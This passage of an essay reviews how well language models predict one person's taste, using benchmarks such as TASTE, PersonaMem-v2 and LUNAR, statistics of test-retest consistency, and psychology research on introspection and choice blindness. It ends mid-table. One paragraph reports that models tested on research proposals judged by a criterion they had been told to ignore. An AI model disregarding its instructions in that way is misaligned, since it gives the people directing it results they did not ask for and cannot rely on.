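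In the recorded discussions, 17% of the discarded disagreements came from one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% from one not knowing about earlier work. Different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise accounted for 23%, and weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently for 21%. A second reading would remove the misreadings, but the differences in weighting look much more like personal taste, and a benchmark that selects for agreement will tend to leave them out.

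### What 92 pairs can resolve

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026, each at the highest reasoning setting they completed. The average score was 52%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest, at 41%. Newer models were not obviously better than older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest, scored 56%, and Claude Opus 5, the newest, scored 51%.

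For a model that guesses, the standard error on 92 pairs is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or 5.2 percentage points, so 95% of guessing models would score between about 40% and 60%. Fable 5 is at the edge of that range, and it is also the best of 19. If 19 people tossed coins for all 92 pairs, the luckiest would score about 60% on average and the unluckiest about 40%, which is almost exactly the range of the models' scores. The comparison is rough because models share many of their mistakes and coin-tossers don't. Still, the headline scores give very little reason to rank one model above another. To have an 80% chance of telling a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 55% of the time, a benchmark would need around 1,500 pairs, assuming that the two models' errors are unrelated. The real position is somewhat worse than the formula suggests, since the 92 pairs draw on only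 50 proposals.

Fable 5's accuracy improved with more reasoning effort, which is some further evidence that its result was not just luck. From low to maximum effort, accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when the model compared proposals and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time. No other model improved in both formats, though both results rest on the same 92 pairs.

Fable 5 also did much worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same research question. With the questions visible, it scored 31% on these 18 pairs, compared with 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Researchers and models both had instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations suggest that they often decided on that basis when the proposals shared a question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs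 by 17 points on average. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but if the effect is real, this part of the gap between models and researchers comes from models not following an instruction they already had, rather than from missing evidence.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Human agreement could have been between 70% and 82%, depending on which repeated pairs were dropped. Removing every pair that contains any of the four most repeated proposals leaves 52 pairs, on which human agreement is about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. The researchers had also discussed the proposals before giving the scores that were counted, while the models had no such discussion. Most models seem to be worse at this than researchers who have discussed a proposal and feel sure about it, but it is much less clear that they are worse than a researcher working alone.

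### Whose taste the labels record

Each correct answer in the benchmark is one person's preference. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92, and a second supplied 27. In the main test, the model had to predict a specific researcher's judgment, but it was given only a code for that researcher and a description of the group's background. The best it could do was predict what safety researchers in general would prefer, so the test measured its population prior.

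The models also had the researchers' written scoring guide, so the test did not measure only what they had learned in training. Without the guide, Fable 5 scored 46%.

Baig and colleagues also gave the models the researchers' scores, rankings and comments on other proposals, which makes this a test with fixed evidence. When these examples were added to the guide, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 went from 59% to 66%, and the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went from 48% to between 54% and 60%. Fable 5 barely changed, and Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. With only 92 pairs, any one of these changes could be due to chance.

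The models' explanations suggest that they used the examples to find simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tends to favour. Baig and colleagues want models to acquire good research judgment in general, so they consider such rules flawed. But for predicting one person's choices, such a rule is a crude start. An assistant that noticed the editor's dislike of scenes at dawn would predict her choices better without understanding openings any better.

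### Group tastes that models get wrong

A population prior is useful only if it describes the population accurately. One large test used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to simulate 554,940 respondents to the Survey of Public Participation in the Arts, an American survey of what people watch, read and listen to. The simulated respondents liked far more things than real ones do, and their tastes were linked to social position in the wrong ways. Some of the class differences were out of date, and the differences by gender and race were close to caricature. The sample size makes random error negligible but doesn't reduce bias, because the same few models produced every answer.

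The simulations overestimated liking, which would be fairly easy to correct by lowering every forecast if the error were uniform. They also badly distorted which tastes tend to go together, and this matters more for elicitation. If the editor says she admires a certain essayist, her answer is useful only when the model has learned what else that essayist's admirers tend to like. A model with the wrong associations will draw a false conclusion from a true answer, and more questions of the same sort may make it more confident in the mistake.

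### When the evidence is a written profile

The second column of the editor's table compares how well models of different ability use the same evidence. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes this as easy as possible by stating the person's characteristics outright. The researchers expanded 20 real user profiles into a large set of invented ones and used 200 of those in the benchmark. Each test gives a model a profile, a question such a person might ask, and two answers, and the model has to pick the answer that suits the person better. Nine human annotators supplied the correct choices, and the researchers discarded pairs on which the annotators agreed too little. The benchmark has 8,298 test cases, so small differences are easier to detect than in TASTE.

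Larger models did better. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, accuracy rose from 71.4% with 7 billion parameters to 77.6% with 32 billion. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, had no clear advantage. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 79.9%, and GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, scored 80.0%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are outdated, but comparisons between models of the same period are still informative.

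It is not surprising that reasoning added little, because the profiles already stated most of what a model would otherwise have had to infer. If the editor's profile says that she prefers plain statements, a model only has to recognise which answer fits. When Tao and colleagues replaced the profile with notes retrieved from the person's record, most models did no better than with no personal information. In one case, a user from north-east China asked what to eat after skiing. The system retrieved notes about a fat-loss diet but nothing about where the user lived, and a more capable model could not have worked that out from those notes.

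The annotators were also judging for a fictional person. Their majority choice records what outsiders think someone with this profile would want, and a real person with the same profile might disagree with all nine annotators.

### When the evidence is scattered hints

People seldom list their preferences for a chatbot. In *PERSONAMEM-V2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) invented 1,000 users who mostly reveal their preferences in passing. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to polish an email that mentions what she likes to eat. Many conversations later, she asks for advice, and the model has to choose among four reasonable answers, only one of which fits that preference. Random guessing would score 25%.

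None of the six OpenAI models tested, all from 2025, reached 60% on this task. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, both reasoning models, did best. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in interpreting the hints. This fits reasonably well with the result for explicit profiles: reasoning helps when a model has to infer a preference from hints, but adds little when the preference is stated outright. However, the models differ in much besides reasoning, so the comparison is only suggestive.

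Averaged over the models, accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fit a stereotype of the user's background, 41.6% for neutral ones, and 33.0% for preferences that went against the stereotype. The models appear to have fallen back on the population prior when they failed to infer the individual's preferences.

Some reliance on the prior is correct. When a past text is too weak to change the best guess, as in the earlier example, a model should predict B for every editor. It will then be right about everyone with the usual taste and wrong about everyone else. That gap is even larger than the one Jiang and colleagues found, so a gap alone doesn't prove that a model reasons badly. In this benchmark, however, the conversations were supposed to contain enough to identify the right answer. The researchers kept only questions that models could not answer without the history and whose correct answer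 matched the stated preference. So a large part of the gap probably does come from models reading the conversations poorly. Whatever the cause, the default works worst for users with unusual tastes, who most need the model to learn about them.

Jiang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small 4-billion-parameter model, on 18,000 questions about other invented users. It scored 53.8% on the multiple-choice questions, while the much stronger GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6%. The conversations evidently contained usable information that GPT-5-Chat had not used. But GPT-5 generated the training and test questions by the same procedure, so the small model may have learned where that procedure tends to put clues, and it might do less well with an editor's real email.

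### When size stops helping

App records are even less like a written profile. In *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models twelve weeks of such records for 150 invented users, covering clothing, food, housing and travel. They modelled the records on anonymised logs from a real commercial platform. GPT-5.1 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it used what the records revealed. The tested models received the full logs in one condition and only the relevant records in another.

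Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters is not decisive. This conclusion and the finding from written profiles look less contradictory when compared directly than they first seem.

| Parameters | Written profile (Qwen2.5) | Full logs (Qwen3) | Relevant records only (Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | not tested | 1.81 | 2.41 |
| 7 or 8 billion | 71.4% | 2.56 | 3.12 |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 2.60 | 3.27 |
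| 32 billion | 77.6% | 2.42 | 3.12 |

In both studies, increasing model size helps at first and then helps much less. The largest Qwen3 model in the table does worse than the next two largest on the full logs, but it matches the 8-billion-parameter model once somebody has picked out the relevant records. It seems to have had particular trouble finding the evidence.

Parameter count is also a poor measure of capability. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 2.91 on the full logs, while a similarly designed 35-billion-parameter model from the later Qwen3.6 generation scored 3.63. The later model also narrowly beat a Qwen3.5 model more than ten times its size. Someone choosing a model for the editor would learn more from testing models on her choices than from comparing their sizes.

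The same study allows a rough comparison of capability with evidence. On questions that needed records from several areas of life, Kimi-K2.6, one of the strongest models, scored 4.14 with all the relevant records but 3.11 with records from only one area. Ling-2.6-Flash, a weaker model, scored 3.12 with all the records, so the stronger model lost its whole advantage when it had only part of the evidence. Complete records also did not make up for low capability in the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. It scored only 2.32 with them, and on questions with four relevant records, its score rose little as the researchers added the records one by one.

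However, these scores reward access to evidence partly by design. The scoring guide for each question lists facts from the records that a good answer should use, so a model that never received those facts must lose marks. Nobody asked real users whether they preferred the better-informed answer.

### When there is too much to read

*Long Context, Less Focus* (Gu, 2026) tested the effect of giving a model more text by placing an invented user's preferences in texts of between 1,000 and 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The models chose among five answers to a vague request. Four were near misses, such as one that left out a single requirement.

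Accuracy fell for every model that Gu tested at both lengths. Gemini 3 Flash went from 79% to 58% and GPT-5.2 from 66% to 49%. The decline was less steady than Gu's description suggests. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, scored 57% at 32,000 tokens and 64% at 64,000 before dropping to 52%. That temporary rise may be noise, because the longest tests contain only 156 cases each, which gives a margin of error of about eight points.

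Gu explains the decline by the way language models weigh what they read. A mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a share of a fixed total. Suppose that 10 tokens state the editor's preference, and that each gets 100 times the weight of an irrelevant token. In a text of 1,000 tokens they receive

(10 × 100) / (10 × 100 + 990) ≈ 50%

of the attention. In a text of 128,000 tokens the same calculation gives about 0.8%. Gu proves that under certain assumptions the share shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

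The argument relies heavily on treating a single attention step in isolation and assuming that relevant tokens do not stand out more strongly as the text grows. Real models combine many such steps, and the best ones lost about a quarter of their accuracy when the text became 128 times longer, far less than the calculation alone would suggest. So the proof identifies a real difficulty for models, but doesn't show that better ones cannot overcome it. The extra text also doesn't remove any information about the user, so a more capable model or a good search could still find it.

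Jiang and colleagues found no significant improvement when they shortened their conversation histories from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, which appears to conflict with Gu's result. The results may differ because Jiang and colleagues removed conversations about programming and mathematics, which a model can easily recognise as irrelevant to someone's taste in food. Gu's extra text continues the description of the same user. The distracting records in the app logs also concern the user's own daily life, and the relevant records alone always gave better results than the full logs. If this explanation is right, adding a hundred pages of tax law to the editor's prompt would do little harm, but adding as many pages of her correspondence about page layouts and late copy could do more, because much of it would look like evidence about her taste in openings.

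### Real judges and invented users

Much of the disagreement among these findings comes from differences in what the models received and in whose taste they had to predict.

| Benchmark | Evidence about the person | Whose taste | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | None in the main test | Real researchers | Too few pairs to rank models |
| PersonaFeedback | Written profile | Invented users, with human annotators | Size helps, reasoning does not |
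| PersonaMem-v2 | Hints in conversations | Invented users | Reasoning models lead |
| LUNAR | App records | Invented users based on real patterns | Newer models often lead, larger ones not always |
| PAPerBench (Gu's benchmark) | Preferences within a long text | Invented users | Leading models score higher, but also decline |

Only one of the five benchmarks used real judges, and its main test gave the models no evidence about them. The other four supplied plenty of evidence, but about invented people. None of the five therefore provides results for the editor's table, which covers a real person about whom there is plenty of evidence. Studies of digital twins, language models that answer as a particular real person using that person's data, come closer.

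To create an invented user, the researchers, or a model working for them, first wrote down the user's preferences and then produced conversations or records to match. A model that recovers those written preferences has nothing more to learn about the user's taste. The editor's standard is tacit, and she has never put it into words. She also gets tired, changes her mind and contradicts herself, which invented users do only if somebody includes it in their design.

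Testing models on invented users may also inflate their scores. A language model makes up a person using the associations it has learned between tastes, and the simulated arts respondents suggest that these associations can be badly wrong. A tested model with similar associations could then score well by making the same mistakes, which would lower its score with the editor.

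## Measuring how consistent the person's own judgments are

If a model correctly predicts 80 of the editor's 100 choices, some of the 20 misses may come from inconsistency in her own judgments. She might decide a few of the pairs differently on another day, and no model can match both answers. To estimate how much the model can improve, we first need to measure how often she makes the same choice when she sees the same pair again.

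Two weeks after the first session, she judges some of the same pairs again, mixed with new ones and in a new order. The delay gives her time to forget her first answers. Her test-retest consistency is the percentage of repeated pairs on which she makes the same choice. Swapping the two openings on the page also helps, because it keeps a habit of choosing one side from being mistaken for taste. Suppose she always prefers the same opening in 80% of pairs and picks whichever is on the right in the rest. Her measured consistency would be 100% if the layout stayed the same, but 80% if the openings swapped sides.

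### Why a model can match her better than she matches herself

Suppose the editor has a stable preference about each pair, and each answer she gives matches it with probability *p*. Two of her answers agree if both match the preference or both miss it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If *p* is 0.9, agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. In practice one observes the agreement and works back to *p*:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

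A consistency of 82% therefore implies that 90% of her answers match her stable preferences. A model that correctly predicted all those preferences would match 90% of her recorded answers, so a model could score above 82%. She matches only 82% of them herself because noise can affect her repeated answers as well as the recorded ones.

The same reasoning gives a fairer reading of the model's 80%. If its mistakes are unrelated to her noise, it must be right about her stable preference in a proportion *m* of pairs, where

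0.80 = 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m)

This gives an *m* of 87.5%. The model is wrong about her taste on about one pair in eight, rather than one in five.

The formula assumes that she is equally reliable on every pair, which is unlikely. At the other extreme, she might be certain about 64% of the pairs and answer at random on the other 36%. She would still agree with herself 82% of the time, but a perfect model would match her only 82% of the time, because no model can predict random answers better than chance. Most people are presumably somewhere between these two cases. With stable preferences and independent answers, a consistency of 82% means that the best possible accuracy is between 82% and 90%.

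Memory can make her look more reliable than she is. Suppose only 80% of her answers match her stable preferences, but she remembers half of her first answers and repeats them. Her measured consistency is then 84%, and the formula gives a *p* of 91%. A real change of mind can make her look less reliable than she is. If she answers without noise but her preference changes on 18% of the pairs between sessions, her consistency is 82%, yet a model of her earlier taste could match all her earlier answers. The formula also counts her reactions to unrecorded circumstances as noise, so a model that knows about those circumstances might do better than 90%.

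Calculating *p* from retest accuracy works only for choices between two options. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a retest accuracy of 81.72% for a large American survey. That average combines exact matches with closeness on numerical scales, so it does not imply a *p* of 90%.

A small number of repeats gives only a rough estimate. If the editor repeats 30 pairs and agrees with herself on 82% of them, the margin of error is about 14 points, and *p* could be anywhere from 80% to 98%. With 100 repeats, the range narrows to between 85% and 94%. Repeats can also make her labels more accurate. If *p* is 90% and she judges each pair three times, her majority answer will match her stable preference 97% of the time. These extra judgments may be more useful on the pairs used for testing, where a wrong label makes a good model look bad, than on the pairs the model learns from.

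### Separating personal taste from noise

Consistency also affects how personal taste appears to be. Among the safety researchers whose preferences Baig and colleagues collected, two people working alone agreed on only 53% of the pairs. We would expect this rate from two people with firm but different tastes, but also from two people who answer almost at random. Showing each person the same pairs again would distinguish these cases.

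Leder and colleagues collected ratings of artworks and faces that show how large the difference can be. Their breakdown implies the following approximate correlations between two sets of ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Abstract artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, a week apart | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Two different raters | 0.19 | 0.50 |

People were nearly as consistent when they re-rated artworks as when they re-rated faces, but they agreed with each other much less about the artworks. Low agreement between people therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they lack settled opinions.

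After setting aside how high each rater scores overall, about 81% of the variation in artwork ratings and 50% in face ratings was not shared between raters. With only one session, all of this would have looked like personal taste. The second session lowered the personal share to 74% for artworks and 36% for faces. The correction is larger for faces because personal taste was a smaller part of those ratings.

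The same correction works for choices. Suppose the editor and a colleague each have a *p* of 90% and agree on 66% of pairs. If their noise is independent, their stable preferences must match on 75% of pairs, since 0.75 × 82% + 0.25 × 18% is 66%, so they share more taste than their raw agreement suggests. The model needs evidence about the editor in particular for the remaining 25%.

### Whether people know what influenced them

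These calculations assume that the answers reflect a stable preference. Psychologists have found cases where people apparently had no such preference but still explained their choices easily.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewers suggested it. In another survey, 378 people judging four different nightgowns also favoured the right-hand end.

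Another of their experiments is closer to the editor's work. They had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the full text, and others read a version that left out the description of the messy crib, the description of the baby, or both. The cuts made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported. Yet 86% of those who had read about the crib said that description had increased the impact. Students who had not read the descriptions predicted that they would have much the same effects.

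Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices mainly with general theories about what causes what, rather than by observing their own minds. If the editor says that a detail about the surveyor's wet boots makes opening A work, she may be applying a theory about vivid detail. An easy check is to remove the boots and have her judge the opening again some weeks later, though testing one opening would prove little. The Updike result is an average, so a passage that moved some readers and annoyed as many others would also show no overall effect, even though some of those who said it had moved them would have been right.

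In the original paper, Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong about themselves, although the researchers' own predictions about what would influence people were no better. They also grant that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies cannot show that people can never report accurately.

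Newell and Shanks's 2014 critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, disputes the standard reading of the stocking survey. Shoppers usually examine items from left to right. If they keep the latest item whenever it seems no worse than the one before, they will end up with the right-most pair. They are then correct to say that they chose on quality, because they compared quality, and position only determined the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks liken this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that introspection is about the process of deciding, not about what caused that process. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept many of Newell and Shanks's criticisms of method but think they understate the evidence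 for unconscious influences.

The dispute over whether the shoppers were mistaken matters less for prediction, because on either account they had no prior preference among the identical stockings. A model could have predicted which pair they would take next fairly well from the order in which they looked, but not from their explanations that they valued quality.

More recent evidence suggests that people can know a good deal about how they make choices when the options are described as lists of attributes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these weights with the ones that best explained their choices. The average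 correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which made their weights easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when such people were excluded. Participants described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all the same choices, so they were probably not just inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

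A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge about food. Asked which attribute mattered most to them, only 12.9% of 471 participants named the one that appeared most important in their choices. But each participant made only 27 choices among foods with nine attributes, so the estimate of what mattered most to each person must have been noisy, and some of the mismatch would have appeared even if everyone had perfect self-knowledge.

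We can learn little about openings from either study, because the homes came with labels such as size and kitchen quality, and participants only had to say how much each had mattered. The editor isn't given scores for rhythm and surprise. She has to notice these qualities before she can weigh them, and tacit taste may be largely the ability to notice them.

### How giving reasons changes the answer

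Asking the editor to explain each choice can make a test more informative, but explaining may also change what she chooses.

In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The correlation with the experts was 0.11 for students who gave reasons about the jams and 0.55 for those who didn't, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. In a second study, 243 students chose among university courses, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion.

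Wilson and Schooler think that people who look for reasons settle on ones that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then give those reasons too much weight. The editor may find "gets to the point sooner" easier to defend than "sounds like us". If she has to write a reason for every choice, she may start to favour openings that get to the point.

Some students in the second study rated every attribute of every course instead of analysing their reasons. They also moved away from expert opinion, apparently because the exercise made the options seem more alike. In the Bradley-Terry model, this would shrink the difference between two options' scores. If the editor's scores for A and B differ by 2.0, she will choose her favourite 88% of the time and agree with herself on 79% of repeats. If a long questionnaire about each opening halves the difference, those figures fall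 to 73% and 61%, so the measurement itself would make her taste appear much noisier.

Critics have raised several problems with the jam study. The MIT Press Reader article, adapted from a book by Newell and Shanks, points out that the students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had just given, so they may have been trying to appear consistent. Most also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they had to compare them from memory. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote their reasons straight after each tasting and agreed with the experts more closely, but five is far too few to settle the matter.

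The choice of measure is a larger problem for personal taste, because agreement with experts measures shared taste. A student who comes to disagree with the experts may have become confused, or may have realized that she likes a jam they dislike. In a follow-up article, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a changed attitude is not necessarily worse and might even be better informed, but they argue that giving reasons can leave people less satisfied with what they choose. Later satisfaction is the more suitable measure for the editor, since she may have good reason to disagree with other editors.

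Until someone has tested whether explaining her choices changes them, it is safer to collect all the choices first and ask for explanations afterwards. Another option is to have her explain only half of the pairs. If her consistency is clearly lower on that half, or her choices there lean towards what she has been writing about, explaining is changing her judgments.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but that no experimental programme was carrying it forward. They had already found a new way to study the problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the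 experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

Many people did not notice the exchange and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Their explanations were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as those they gave for real choices. The researchers call this "choice blindness". Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out that people noticed but were afraid to say so.

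The trick is fairly easy to pull off with faces. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* notes that an independent group had judged the two faces in each pair equally attractive, so many participants may hardly have preferred one to the other. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, used products that were easier to tell apart. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers sampled their choice again. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Later experiments have extended the method to other kinds of decision, including investments, and *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that the effect persists after accounting for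 attention, engagement and social pressure.

Choice blindness is evidence that people do not reliably check an outcome against what they chose a moment earlier, but the experiments do not show that these people had no preferences. A shopper might choose cinnamon-apple every week and still miss a switch she had no reason to expect. To find out whether her preference is stable, the researchers would have to repeat the choice without switching what she chose.

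This matters for any record of the editor's judgments. Suppose the software swaps two labels by mistake and records that she preferred A when she chose B. If it then asks her what she liked about A, she may give a sensible answer. The record now contains a wrong choice and a sincere explanation that supports it, and a model will treat each as evidence for the other. Asking her to confirm her recorded choices is therefore a weak check. It is much better to show her the pair again without the label.

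### Preferences that form during the choice

People can also form a preference in response to how the options are presented. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people choose between two programmes to fight a disease. Their preferences change depending on whether the results are described as lives saved or lives lost, even though the numbers are equivalent. Toubia and colleagues found this effect in their American sample, and again when the same people repeated the problem weeks later.

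Each participant saw the same version both times, which is right for measuring how repeatable an answer is, but a consistent reaction to the wording also raises the consistency score. A person might prefer the first programme whenever the description mentions lives saved and the second whenever it mentions lives lost. She would still look perfectly consistent in a survey that never changed the description.

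Someone who is confident of a preference may not have had it beforehand. In *The feeling of preference*, Sela and Simonson (2025) propose that people can feel that they have a preference, or could form one, before they have seen any options and without an earlier preference to recall. If this is right, the editor could sincerely say that she knows what she wants from an opening written as a diary entry, even though she has never judged one.

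A preference that forms on the spot can still be predictable. The people who chose the rightmost stockings had no stored preference, yet their choices followed a pattern. If the editor judges a diary opening by comparing it with the last three issues, a model given those issues might predict her judgment before she makes it. It would have to model how she reaches a judgment, because she has not yet formed one.

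### Hidden, noisy or not yet formed

When a model predicts the editor badly, the pattern of her repeated answers helps to show what would improve it.

If she rejects every scene set at dawn, regardless of its layout or description, her preference is stable. A model that keeps recommending such scenes either lacks this information or has failed to use it. One direct question or a few past rejections may be enough to correct the model.

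If she picks B over A six times out of ten and nothing explains the switches, more evidence will help only a little. Ten repeats may show that she leans towards B, but a model that always predicts B will still be wrong four times in ten, and 0.97 bits of uncertainty will remain about each choice. These mistakes matter little if she switches because the openings are about equally good. They may matter more if she switches because she is tired, since she might care a great deal about the difference the next morning. In that case, asking her at a better time could help more than another fifty comparisons.

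When a person has not yet formed a preference, a general question is likely to produce a plausible guess. It is better to write two diary openings and let her react to them. Her reaction may then persist, so she gives the same answer two weeks later and every time after that. High consistency therefore does not prove that the preference existed before the first session.

To detect judgments that depend on presentation, one can repeat half of the pairs with only the sides swapped, and repeat the other half beside different articles or with different descriptions. If the editor is consistent on 82% of the unchanged pairs and 65% of the changed ones, the gap is 17 points. With 25 pairs in each half, the margin of error on that gap is about 24 points, so it could easily be luck. With 100 in each half, the margin is about 12 points, and the gap would be fairly convincing. That requires 400 judgments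 over two sessions, which would take her a little over an hour at ten seconds each.

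## Choosing between stated criteria and recorded judgments

The editor has an hour to prepare an assistant that will screen openings for her. She could write down what she looks for, or she could go through a folder of old openings and note which ones she ran and which she cut. Written criteria can miss part of her taste, either because she leaves out something another person could have put into words for her or because nobody could put it into words. Her past decisions avoid both problems, but they also reflect whatever else affected them, such as a late advertisement that left no room for a long opening.

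### What experts leave out

The tutoring study by Cho and colleagues is mainly evidence about the first problem, because it compared two written guides. One was the three-step framework from interviews with four expert tutors, and the other was a guide that GPT-4o derived from 320 tutoring conversations. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.246 points higher with the derived guide, on a ten-point scale that averages usefulness, caring and sounding human.

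In a second experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote the replies themselves, after reading one of several guides or none. Those without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts on usefulness and caring. Those given the interview framework, which was the experts' own account, scored 0.43 below. Those given the derived guide scored 0.517 higher than the interview framework group and 0.09 above the experts, though the lead over the experts was indistinguishable from zero.

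Most of this advantage was in caring. GPT-4o's replies gained 0.448 points on caring from the derived guide but only 0.170 on usefulness, and the smaller gain could be chance. The novices' replies also differed clearly on caring but not on usefulness. The derived guide has tutors begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement. The experts had mentioned encouragement too, but the interview framework lists it as one of about ten possible strategies, which made it easy to overlook.

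Format seems to explain much of the result. When Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o compress what it had learned from the conversations into three steps, the guide was no longer detectably better than the interview framework for GPT-4o or for the novices. General tips from a college's tutor-training page also did about as well overall as the full derived guide, although the derived guide scored 0.404 higher on usefulness. An interviewer might have closed much of the gap by asking the same four tutors for eight concrete instructions.

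Another weakness is that GPT-4o did most of the scoring. It rated its own replies, written with the derived guide, 0.675 points above those of the experts whose behaviour the guide describes. This may be because the experts typed short answers, or because GPT-4o is biased towards the kind of reply it writes. Experienced tutors' average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more to a pupil who still has the wrong answer. Grok 4 Fast gave similar scores, and two Claude models reproduced the main pattern when they did every step themselves, so the result doesn't depend on one model's bias towards its own prose. Language models could still share a bias towards encouraging replies. The comparison between guides is more trustworthy than the comparison with the experts, because GPT-4o wrote the replies on both sides.

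The study suggests that the editor could get better criteria with little effort by having a capable model draft them from her folder instead of writing them from memory. The model has to be capable, because Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, produced guides that did worse than the interview framework.

### Programs, criteria and a trained model

A guide derived from behaviour may still miss whatever cannot be put into text. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this loss by comparing the best criteria they could find with a model trained directly on judgments.

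Their dataset has 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments, arranged in 42 prediction tasks from mathematics, programming, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. About 16 million of the judgments are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest come from totals such as likes. The researchers used decisions people had already made while working or reading, rather than asking anyone for ratings. Examples include whether a conference accepted a paper, which articles a news site put on its homepage, and how many upvotes a story received.

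They describe a preference as a sum:

preference = what a program can check + what a written criterion adds + what only a trained model adds + noise and personal taste

Each task has three models. The first uses only programs, such as one that checks whether a software change makes a failing test pass. The second adds written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud" for a story, and a language model scores every text on each criterion. The third is Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, trained on the texts and the outcomes, with the criterion scores as extra input. The articulability gap is the third model's lead over the second. Because of the data processing inequality, the gap cannot in principle be negative when the criteria come from the same judgments.

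The second model is much stronger than a list of criteria in a prompt. The researchers used four algorithms to generate criteria from texts and their outcomes, and also drew on 53,413 criteria collected from rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. The model then learned from the judgments how much weight to give each criterion. An editor who writes ten criteria from memory has none of these advantages, so her list would probably do worse.

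A gap could still appear because the search missed some criteria. Spangher and colleagues estimate how much by a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If almost every animal in today's traps belongs to a species already on the list, few species can be left to find. For criteria, the bound is

value still missing ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

where G is the improvement from the latest round of searching and μ is the probability that the next proposal is new. If the last round improved the score by 0.005 and one proposal in five was new, the missing criteria would be worth at most 0.005 × 0.2 / 0.8, or about 0.001. The bound assumes that valuable criteria tend to turn up early. The researchers tested it by pretending to stop their searches at 30 earlier points, and the later gains stayed within the bound every time. It could still fail if one rare criterion were worth a great deal.

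The opposite error occurs when a trained model does well for the wrong reasons. A story may get more upvotes because its author posted it at a busy hour, and the text may contain traces of that hour. The researchers looked for cues that come from outside the text or that merely accompany another cue, and had a language model judge whether each remaining cue was related to quality. They then deleted each false cue, compared only texts that were alike in that respect, or subtracted its effect from the models' scores. To test the procedure, they planted false cues, including a footnote mark on 55% of successful jokes and 15% of unsuccessful ones, and it detected them all.

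Deciding what counts as spurious takes some judgment too. Length and genre predict votes, and a reader who prefers short horror stories might reasonably call that her taste. The researchers acknowledge that once they control for genre, they are measuring which horror stories people prefer to other horror stories.

### The story-upvote task

The clearest worked example is a Reddit forum where people write short stories in response to a prompt and readers vote on them. The measure is AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen popular story a higher score than a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

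| Model | AUC |
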